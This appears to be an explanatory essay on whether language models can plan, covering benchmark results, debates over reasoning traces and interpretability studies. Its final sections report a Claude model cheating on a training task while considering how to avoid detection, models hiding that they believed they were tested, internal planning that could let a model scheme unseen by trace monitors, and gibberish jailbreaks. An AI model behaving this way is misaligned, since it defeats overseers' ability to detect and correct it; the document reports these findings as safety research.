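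Byrnes had used aliens to argue the opposite. If astronomers saw a fleet of spaceships getting closer every year, nobody could calculate the danger from past data, but calling it negligible would plainly be wrong. The two cases differ because here somebody has seen the fleet. AI in 2023 was in between, since nobody had seen a machine capable of taking over, but companies were openly spending billions of dollars to build AI as capable as people. If the probabilities are too unreliable to use, a figure close to zero is as unreliable as a high one.

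Bengio wrote in 2024 that, with stakes this high, people who say there is nothing to worry about should have very strong evidence. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* sets the bar for concern at only a 1 percent chance that technology humanity might not survive will arrive within a decade. That seems a reasonable case for research, which is cheap, but it is harder to defend as a case for expensive restrictions, which might achieve nothing if the danger is 50 years away or comes from a different kind of AI.

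The forecast can affect whether someone supports a pause in training very large models. Byrnes thought a pause would probably backfire if language models were a dead end, because researchers would put more effort into new algorithms, which he considered the real route to danger. Someone who shared his alarm but expected language models to become dangerous might well want the pause.

Mitchell argued in the debate that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Byrnes answered that by this logic every problem is a distraction from every other. He accepted that money and careers are limited, but said that dividing them sensibly requires estimating how large the risk is, and that the distraction argument depends on the risk being tiny.

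Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that people will eventually have to deal with existential risk but that more urgent harms should come first. It cites a remark, attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that compares such worries to fearing overpopulation on Mars. It also describes a survey in which 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The limitations it gives as grounds for such doubts include difficulty with long-term planning, poor memory, and trouble generalizing beyond the training data.

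Bengio could have agreed with the 76 percent, since he never assumed that scaling would be enough. He disagrees with Brookings about how much time is left and how long preparation will take. He wrote that new laws and treaties can take years or even decades. In July 2025, Brookings thought there was "plenty of time", partly because it saw no evidence that AI agents were close to matching even an ordinary human technician at AI research. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the research at the leading companies, so anyone who had waited for that sign would have had little more than a year's notice.

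## Whether language models can now solve formal planning problems

Kambhampati's group tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on Blocksworld within a week of its release in September 2024. Earlier models had scored low on the group's standard problems, but o1-preview did not. Later models did much better still, although some newer tests still seem to show that language models can't plan.

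### The PlanBench team tests o1

o1-preview solved 587 of the group's 600 Blocksworld problems, or 97.8 percent, as Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). No earlier model had solved more than 376. On Mystery Blocksworld, where every earlier model had scored below 5 percent, it solved 317, or 52.8 percent. The group suspected that the Mystery vocabulary might have got into the training data, so it also tried new names made of random characters. o1-preview still solved 224. In a longer study the next month, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, added Logistics, where o1-preview solved 94 percent of 200 problems and 52 percent after obfuscation. GPT-4 had solved 14 percent of the ordinary version.

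The group had called language models approximate retrievers, but it now wrote that o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner". It also treated reasoning models as a new kind of system, which let it keep saying that language models couldn't plan. That distinction has become harder to defend because the Chinese company DeepSeek built a comparable reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, by applying reinforcement learning to a language model, and R1 still writes its answers one token at a time.

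o1-preview did much worse when plans got longer. On 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest solutions took 20 to 40 steps, it solved only 26, mostly ones that needed fewer than 28 steps. Another early evaluation, *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (2024), credited the model's progress largely to checking its own work, but found that it kept track of the situation less reliably as problems became more complex.

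o1-preview also had trouble recognizing when a problem had no solution. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 Blocksworld problems impossible by adding a conflicting condition to the goal, much like asking for block A to sit on both B and C. The model correctly called 27 impossible, returned an empty plan for 19, and wrote a full plan for the other 54. When the problems used random names, it recognized only 16 and wrongly called 11.5 percent of solvable problems impossible. Recognizing an impossible goal is useful in itself, for example when a security team wants to know whether any sequence of actions would let an attacker into its network.

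Testing o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4, and the group spent nearly $1,900 on the o1 models in less than a week. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds on average, and almost two minutes when the names in the problems were random.

### Language models against competition winners

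PlanBench's standard problems were too easy to measure how much later models had improved. In the May 2026 version of their study, Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench's standard set.

Each language model received the formal rules, the task, solved examples from two other domains, and a short checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked its plan. The classical planners were LAMA, a common baseline, and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. The obfuscated version replaced every name with a random string, which does not affect the classical planners, so their scores are the same in both columns.

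| Solver | Standard tasks solved, of 360 | Obfuscated tasks solved, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, seven months after o1-preview, but it isn't a reasoning model and solved almost none of the tasks. GPT-5 came out that August and solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the jump to GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning. That seems right, because DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, also solved far more tasks than GPT-4.1.

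Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is too small to show that it is the better planner. Each model had only one attempt per task, and some of the differences look like luck. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 39 Blocksworld tasks with random names but only 35 with ordinary ones. The comparison also scores each planner separately, and someone who ran all three planners on every task would have solved at least 253. It is safer to conclude that the best language model had caught up with the best individual planners, which would have seemed absurd in 2023.

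The totals also hide large differences between domains.

| Domain | What the planner has to do | Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Floortile | Have robots paint a pattern on floor tiles | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 30 | 34 | 33 |
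| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Miconic | Take passengers to their floors by elevator | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers | Have planetary rovers collect samples and send data | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts with them | 45 | 44 | 30 |

The language models did best in domains that can be solved by repeating a short routine, such as Childsnack and Spanner. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the old method of putting every block on the table and then building the stacks. The classical planners still clearly outperformed the language models in Rovers and Sokoban. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out, so a careless early move can make the task impossible.

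### Whether the model recognized the disguised puzzles

Obfuscating a puzzle by replacing its names with random strings can fail as a test if the model recognizes the puzzle anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it often did. For example, it identified Sokoban from the grid and the rule for pushing objects. Corrêa and colleagues found that it consistently recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

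Obfuscation reduced the number of tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro solved by seven both in the domains it recognized (from 104 to 97) and in the four it didn't (from 141 to 134). If the model had relied on recognizing the domains to solve the obfuscated tasks, its score should have fallen further in the four it didn't recognize. So it could solve many problems from the rules alone, which GPT-4 had not been able to do in Mystery Blocksworld.

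Some doubt remains because all eight domains come from a public competition. The models may have trained on the domains' rules, and a model could use a familiar structure without naming it in its reasoning. An unpublished domain invented for the test would be a better check.

Unfamiliar names also still make planning harder for the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning on obfuscated tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Obfuscation does more harm to models with lower limits. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) reported that a language model's success rate on Blocksworld fell from 67.5 to 40 percent as more of the terms were renamed. The model's output was capped at 2,048 tokens, so the result is little evidence of how a reasoning model would perform with its full allowance.

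### What a 1,729-step plan implies about errors

The longest valid plan that Corrêa and colleagues found was GPT-5's 1,729-step plan for an elevator task. LeCun's compounding-error argument implies that a plan of that length is nearly impossible for a model with even a modest error rate *e*. His formula, (1 − *e*)ⁿ, gives the following chances of completing 1,729 steps.

| Chance of a fatal error per step | Chance of a valid 1,729-step plan |
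|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 35 million |
| 0.1% | 18% |
| 0.04% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 84% |

To have an even chance of success, GPT-5 could make no more than about one fatal error in 2,500 steps. One plan can't establish the rate that precisely, since a model with a fatal error rate of 0.1 percent per step would still succeed about one time in six. But it does rule out a rate of 1 percent. By the same formula, o1-preview's 26 successes on 110 longer Blocksworld problems imply a fatal error rate between 3.5 and 7 percent per step.

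Those two figures come from different puzzles, and the elevator is the easier one. Delivering one passenger never undoes the delivery of another, so the puzzle has no equivalent of the Sussman anomaly. Each passenger needs at most four actions: the elevator goes to the passenger's floor, the passenger boards, the elevator goes to the destination, and the passenger leaves. The largest task had 470 passengers, so this routine would take at most 1,880 steps. GPT-5's plan may well have carried most of the passengers one at a time. LAMA solved all 45 elevator tasks and never used more than 1,438 steps, so GPT-5's plan was at least a fifth longer than LAMA's for the same task.

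LeCun's formula also counts only the mistakes left in the final plan, so the error rate may be low as much because GPT-5 corrects mistakes in its written reasoning as because it gets each step right the first time. Either way, the formula no longer gives a reason to expect failure after a few dozen steps.

### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, between the releases of o1-preview and GPT-5, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models' accuracy fell to zero on hard enough puzzles. They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules: the Tower of Hanoi, a checkers puzzle, a river crossing, and a version of Blocksworld. They mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, each against a counterpart that doesn't write out reasoning first, and also ran OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts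 at each size of puzzle and could usually write up to 64,000 tokens.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on large ones both scored zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which a reasoning model failed completely, it began to write less reasoning, although it had plenty of tokens left. Supplying a correct method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt didn't help.

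The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the solver moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the work and adds one move:

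moves needed = 2ⁿ − 1

Five disks take 31 moves, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed almost every time. Eight take 255, and by then the models were failing.

The best-known reply to Apple's paper, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), pointed out a mistake in the river-crossing test. In this puzzle, several actors and their agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to solve those cases. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, with most of the reply's writing.) Apple's revised version drops the impossible cases and notes that the models mostly failed from three pairs on, though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings to solve.

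Lawsen also argued that the models failed at the Tower of Hanoi because the answers were too long to write out, but this is convincing only for the largest puzzles. At Lawsen's own estimate of 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution fits within the 64,000-token limit, and an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that accuracy collapsed well before the limit, and suggested that the models were deliberately cutting their answers short, citing one output about stopping "to avoid making this too long". But Shojaee and colleagues found that on eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40. Stopping early doesn't explain an illegal move, which shows that the model has lost track of the disks.

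In Lawsen's other test, several models had to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They usually got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The test suggests that the models had the right method and that their failures on the puzzle came from having to carry it out move by move. It doesn't show that they can work out a method, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could write from memory.

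*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), a replication with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave each side some support. It used only river crossings that had a solution, and Gemini solved them with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. That version is easier than the number of pairs suggests, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across, one pair at a time. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where no such routine works. On the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, so the length of the full solution doesn't explain why Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks on and often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

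Bad test design therefore doesn't explain all of Apple's results, but the models Apple tested are now old. The follow-up study *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models, with no more than eight disks. Newer models have been tested on a similar puzzle to Apple's Blocksworld. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy collapsed at about 30 blocks in Apple's tests, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of Corrêa and colleagues' 45 tasks, which had between 5 and 477 blocks. But Apple's prompt also asked for the fewest possible moves, so its version may have been harder than the number of blocks suggests.

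### ACPBench Hard

A low score on a complete plan doesn't show which part of planning went wrong. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) divides planning into eight smaller tasks, with questions about each in 13 domains. Some tasks concern a single step, such as listing every action that is possible now or saying which facts an action would change. Others require reasoning about every possible sequence of actions, such as naming a fact that can never become true, like a block sitting on itself, or one that every successful plan must make true at some point. In the Sussman problem, for example, every plan has to clear block A.

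o1-preview scored 89 percent on predicting the effects of an action and 80 percent on choosing a next step that brings the goal closer. It scored 66 percent or less on the other six tasks. The marking is strict, since a model that lists nine of ten possible actions gets no credit. Even so, these are poor results for a model that had nearly perfect scores on PlanBench's ordinary Blocksworld.

The abstract of *ACPBench Hard* as published in 2026 still concludes that "current frontier language models" have a long way to go, but its main results for reasoning models come from o1-preview and o1-mini, both released in September 2024. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark's questions on newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families. These are small, downloadable models with at most 27 billion parameters, compared with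 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1. Larger models and longer reasoning improved results on questions about single steps, but neither helped much with questions about what is reachable or unavoidable. The models were also allowed to keep notes in files, listing dead ends and situations they had already visited, but this didn't raise overall accuracy for seven of the eight models that could use the files properly.

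It isn't clear that the largest models have the same weakness. If they do, it would limit their planning less than the scores suggest, because a planner needs only one route that works, while these questions are about all possible routes. The weakness matters more when no route works, and o1-preview's trouble with impossible Blocksworld problems looks like an example of it.

### SokoBench

The simplest of the newer tests, *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026), reduced Sokoban to a corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The player only has to keep walking in the same direction. The corridors were between 5 and 100 squares long and ran in four directions, and the models had eight attempts at each.

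DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, all became unreliable once the solution took more than about 25 moves. This is hard to call a planning failure, since the task involved no decisions. Monti and colleagues attribute the errors mostly to miscounting. The prompt shows the corridor as a row of identical characters, and a model that miscounts them moves the wrong distance. They also had GPT-5-mini describe the corridor to a classical planner, which then found the solution. This helped only modestly, because the model often got the corridor's length wrong.

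In the first version of their paper, Monti and colleagues took the results to suggest "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity". In the published abstract, they instead point to errors that build up when a model writes its answer in a single pass. The second reading fits the evidence better. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, every square had a name, so the models didn't have to count characters in a row, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 15 of 45 proper Sokoban tasks. That is well short of Scorpion Maidu's 22, but it is progress. Monti and colleagues report that Kambhampati's group had found that o1-preview solved only 10 to 12 percent of the group's Sokoban problems alone, and about 43 percent in an LLM-Modulo system.

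### Which of the earlier claims were right

The claim that language models couldn't do formal planning was true of the models that Kambhampati's group tested between 2022 and 2024, and later evidence has, if anything, strengthened it. GPT-4 solved only 10 percent of Mystery Blocksworld problems even when Valmeekam and colleagues gave it a translation back into ordinary Blocksworld terms, so the loss of familiar words doesn't seem to explain its collapse on that test. GPT-4.1 scored zero on obfuscated tasks, which suggests that the claim remained true of models without reasoning training well into 2025.

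Failure at formal planning turned out not to be a limit of language models as such. LeCun said in January 2024 that they couldn't plan anything other than what they had been trained on. By 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was solving newly generated problems, with randomized names, in domains it showed no sign of recognizing. Someone could call that retrieval too, but then a model's reliance on retrieval would no longer be a reason to expect it to fail.

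Kambhampati's argument from fixed computation doesn't cover reasoning models, which write more on harder problems, though Apple found that they stopped doing so near the point where their accuracy collapsed. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the newest model in these comparisons, and companies have since released stronger ones, so the 245 tasks it solved are best treated as a minimum for what language models can do.

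### Shortest plans, guarantees and cost

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they say classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be as short as possible. A Google DeepMind team reported a more favorable result for its company's model, Gemini 3 Pro, in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026). The team gave the model enormous Blocksworld problems in which it had to dig certain blocks out of separate towers and stack them up. It found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 such blocks. A classical planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the problems, though it had only 60 seconds for each.

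These problems are easier than their size suggests. Each wanted block is in its own tower, so digging one out never gets in the way of another. The shortest plan moves every block that is in the way to the table and then builds the new tower, with two actions for each move:

shortest plan = 2 × (blocks in the way) + 2 × (wanted blocks − 1)

If the goal is to stack one block on another, and the two blocks have seven and three blocks on top of them, the shortest plan is to move those ten blocks to the table and then stack one of the two on the other. Each of these 11 moves takes two actions, so the plan takes 22 actions. A model that has learned this procedure doesn't have to search for a shorter plan. In general, finding the shortest Blocksworld plan is much harder than finding a reasonably short one.

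The paper's abstract describes "near-perfect precision", but its detailed results are weaker. On one main set of problems, Gemini 3 Pro found a valid plan about 58 percent of the time and a shortest plan 21 percent of the time. When Bohnet and colleagues put two wanted blocks in each tower, so that work on one could interfere with work on the other, the rate of shortest plans fell to 10 percent, and valid plans were typically 25 to 35 percent longer than necessary.

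A language model may be more useful for optimal planning if it helps a classical planner. Such planners often use a heuristic, an estimate of how far each situation is from the goal. Certain search methods are guaranteed to find a shortest plan if the heuristic never overestimates that distance. *LeanPlan* (2026) has language models write the heuristics and pairs these heuristics with proofs that they never overestimate. The guarantee comes from the proof and the search method, so nobody has to trust the model's judgment.

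When a language model fails to find a plan, a verifier can't show whether one exists. Some classical planners can settle this by searching every possibility, given enough time and memory. A language model's statement that a problem is impossible doesn't prove it, and o1-preview was often wrong about whether problems were solvable.

Language models also still need far more computing resources than classical planners to solve these problems. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory, over a hundred times the memory each classical planner had. Corrêa and colleagues say that language models also use orders of magnitude more energy. A classical planner is therefore usually the better choice for a problem already written in formal language. If the problem is in English, a language model can translate it for the planner with little computation, but someone still has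 to check the translation for errors, such as the corridors of the wrong length that GPT-5-mini produced.

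## Whether the models plan or only imitate planning

A skeptic can accept that reasoning models now solve hard planning problems and still deny that they plan. On this view, training has taught the models to write text that looks like reasoning and often ends in a correct answer, but the text doesn't show how the model reached that answer. Kambhampati is the best-known defender of this position. In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 Quanta Magazine essay, he placed reasoning models "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. His group had called o1 an "approximate reasoner" in 2024, but his working hypothesis is now that reasoning models do approximate retrieval, as earlier language models did.

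He doesn't dispute what the models achieve. When the magazine asked him about the AI solution to the unit distance problem, he said, "We are in wondrous times." But he thinks researchers have too quickly accepted a convenient explanation of those achievements.

### Written reasoning as a memory aid

A reasoning trace is the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. DeepSeek's researchers were especially impressed when R1 wrote "aha" partway through a problem, as if it had suddenly understood something. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that nobody should read traces as signs of understanding. Developers usually reward only the final answer, so a wrong derivation that happens to end correctly gets the same reward as a sound one. A model may write "aha" simply because people's scratch work often contains it.

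They suggest, as a speculation, that a trace works like an addition to the prompt. For many tasks, some extra text exists that makes a correct answer more likely:

chance of success with the task and the added text > chance of success with the task alone

The added text doesn't have to mean anything to a reader. Strings of gibberish, for example, can make chatbots break their safety rules. Training may teach a reasoning model to write whatever makes a new problem more like the ones it trained on. Kambhampati compared this to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter.

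### The maze experiment

Traces in English run for pages and are hard to mark as right or wrong. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, therefore used mazes, where a program can check every step. They trained small language models from scratch, each with about 380 million parameters, on 500,000 mazes drawn on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search method called A* had explored it, and the route to the goal. A* always explores next the square with the lowest score:

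score = steps taken to reach the square + estimated steps from there to the goal

The researchers also trained one model on routes alone and another on swapped traces, which paired each maze with the record of a search through a different maze. A swapped trace has the right format but the wrong walls, start and goal. The table shows the percentage of new mazes each model solved.

| Traces in training | Same kind of maze | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves |
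|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Swapped | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

Swapped traces helped about as much as correct ones. In a second set of models, trained on cave-like mazes, swapped traces helped much more. These models solved 89 percent of similar mazes with swapped traces and 56 percent with correct ones. Accuracy dipped when the researchers swapped only some of the traces, which suggests that a consistent format matters more than correct traces.

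Reinforcement learning also weakened the link between valid traces and correct answers. It raised the accuracy of the cave model with correct traces from 56 to 89 percent, but the share of its correct answers that followed a valid A* trace fell from 81 to 43 percent.

These results are strong evidence against reading a trace as a record of thought, but weaker evidence that the model retrieves routes from memory. The main training set used mazes with 15 by 15 rooms, and more than 10¹⁰⁰ such mazes exist, so the model can't have memorized the routes. A swapped trace also contains no information about the maze being solved, so the model must have worked out the route in computation that never appeared in its text. Writing more tokens may give a model more room to compute. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 study in which strings of dots could replace a written trace.

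The maze models were tiny and did only one thing, although Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model. Traces seem to matter more in larger models. According to the Quanta essay, a 2025 study of leading open models found that 30 to 60 percent of the steps in their traces had minimal effect on their answers to math questions, so the other steps evidently had some effect.

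Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude's written reasoning sometimes matches its internal computation and sometimes may not. When Claude wrote out how to find the square root of 0.64, researchers used tools that partly reveal this computation and saw it compute the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, as it had written. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that the researchers found no sign of with these tools.

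When Claude was asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, as schools teach. Internally, it had estimated the sum and worked out the last digit separately, then combined the two. Its explanation was wrong, but it had used a real method to get the answer.

### Correct answers with the wrong rule

Mitchell's group looked for a similar gap in ConceptARC, its collection of grid puzzles. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, in its October 2026 version, reports tests of OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to solve the puzzles and also state the rule it had found. When the grids came as rows of numbers, o3 did better than people, whose first guesses were right 73 percent of the time. (The human average of 91 percent in the original study allowed three guesses.)

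The researchers then read the rules and judged whether each one captured the concept the puzzle was meant to test. The first column below covers puzzles given as numbers. The other two cover the same puzzles given as images, where the models could also use programming tools.

| Model | Correct answers whose rule missed the concept | Image puzzles solved | Image puzzles with the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|
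| o3 | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

About 7 percent of people's correct answers came with a rule that missed the concept. Some of the models' rules relied on the numbers that stood for colors. A rule like "keep the shape with the highest number" may fit every example, but it would fail if the colors had different numbers. People's rules more often mentioned objects and shapes, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and columns.

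With images, accuracy instead understated the models' ability to abstract, because all three stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid.

The comparison with people is rough because people saw pictures, and the researchers couldn't classify about 19 percent of the rules behind people's correct answers. The models also date from 2025. The researchers judged the models by the rules they stated. If Kambhampati is right that a model's text needn't reflect its computation, o3 may sometimes have used the intended concept when its stated rule didn't capture it, or stated the concept without using it. Still, the study shows that a high score on these puzzles isn't enough to establish humanlike abstraction.

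### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A better test of whether a model looks ahead is to change something inside it and see what happens to the output. Anthropic's researchers did this with a rhyming couplet. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways a model could write a rhyming second line. It could improvise, choosing one word after another and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose "rabbit" first and write a line that leads to it. Anthropic's team found that the model's internal activity represented "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The team had expected to find improvisation and had set out to show it.

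The researchers then suppressed that representation, and the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. In a test on 25 other poems, the line ended with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. The planned word also affected the middle of the line, for instance by making the phrase "like a" more likely. But the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

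Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduces a newer method that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. The method showed that Claude Opus 4.6, too, planned to end its line with "rabbit".

Results from open models are more mixed. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They altered each model's internal activity at a single point near the end of the first line, which changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In one case, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They concluded that this kind of planning is universal in language models.

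*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) applies a stricter test, in which a model's representation of a later word must both cause the model to write that word and shape the words before it. Alibaba's Qwen-3 14B passed in a simple case. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it wrote "an" because it already represented "accountant". The smallest Qwen models always wrote "a". In couplets, the Qwen models often identified a rhyme early, but Hanna and Ameisen did not find that the rhyme shaped the earlier words in the line.

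*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) helps explain the disagreement. Ma and Rui could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in large models from three families. But when they replaced the activity there with activity from a different poem, the rhyme changed in only one model, Google's Gemma-3-27B, and at most 63 percent of the time. The others, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, kept relying on the last word of the first line. These models had information about the rhyme sound at the line break, but they may not yet have selected a specific word, such as "night" to rhyme with "fright".

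Some language models look ahead, at least over short distances. The rhymes in Ma and Rui's tests were about eight tokens away, a much shorter span than a plan with hundreds of steps would need. The finding refutes the idea that a program that writes one token at a time can't prepare for a later one, but it is consistent with approximate retrieval, because a model could retrieve "rabbit" as a rhyme for "grab it" and then write toward it.

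### New proofs as a test of retrieval

Solutions to open mathematical problems are harder to explain as retrieval. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem in one attempt. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers discussed days later in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026).

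One of these problems concerns how many points guarantee a triangle of a single color in a network where every two points are linked and each link has one of *k* colors. With two colors, the answer is six. OpenAI's model proved that the number grows faster than exponentially as colors are added. Gowers hadn't necessarily expected to see this solved in his lifetime.

Approximate retrieval explains why a model's text sounds like a proof, but it less easily explains why the proof is correct. One invalid step can ruin a proof, and most ways of joining familiar steps are invalid. A model that finds a new valid combination is doing much of what mathematicians mean by reasoning, even if every step came from its training text.

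Kambhampati answers that mathematics and programming suit this kind of system unusually well because a computer can check the results. In his view, the model only has to absorb enough examples of what the steps look like to put together something plausible, which a verifier can then accept or reject. He and Mitchell point out that ordinary software often guides and checks the best systems.

Some of the results fit the view that the models only imitate planning. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports on agents that write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The best agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. One might expect a success rate this low, under 3 percent, from a system that makes many guesses and keeps the few that pass.

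But a verifier can't supply a proof that the model never generates, just as feedback rarely led GPT-4 to a correct plan in Mystery Blocksworld. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the unit distance proof came from the model's own reasoning. "When humans reason, we don't use Lean," he said. Outsiders can't fully check his claim, because OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the trace.

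Those who attribute the models' successes to retrieval can also point to uneven results. In June 2026, the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems in a test called First Proof, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). Gowers argued in August that if the models were better than people at every part of mathematics, they would already have produced far more results, given their speed. He had no good account of which problems suited them, but he rejected the idea that they were good only at finding counterexamples. He also expected his description to go out of date quickly.

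Uneven ability is weak evidence for retrieval, since human mathematicians also have strengths and gaps. The new proofs rule out the theory that a model can answer only questions close to ones already answered in its training text. A milder version is still possible, in which models recombine learned steps and learn from verified rewards which combinations tend to work.

### Whether the mechanism matters to danger

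Calling a system's planning an imitation doesn't make anyone safer if the system still gets results. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions. Many people doubted that this was thinking, but that didn't change the result. Likewise, an AI agent that destroys a company's files does the same damage whether it planned its actions or produced them by approximate retrieval.

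How a system works helps predict what it will be able to do next. Kambhampati's account suggests that models will improve fastest where a computer can check the answers and more slowly elsewhere. That would be somewhat reassuring, because no program can check a plan for taking over a country, and a model can't practice carrying one out thousands of times. But it can practice some of the parts, such as breaking into a computer, because a program can check whether the attempt succeeded.

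One way to catch a dangerous plan is to read the model's written reasoning, or trace, but this fails if the trace doesn't show what the model is doing. For this reason, Kambhampati and colleagues advise against relying on traces for safety monitoring, and cite their own finding that seeing a trace makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Hanna and Ameisen warn that planning inside a model could let it scheme without alerting anyone who reads its output. The skeptics' best evidence against written reasoning is therefore also a reason to worry more about capable models.

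Anthropic's method for translating a model's internal activity into text offers some evidence. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the method indicated that the model was considering how to avoid detection. It also suggested that two Claude models believed, more often than they disclosed, that they were being tested. But a model writes these translations, so they need checking too.

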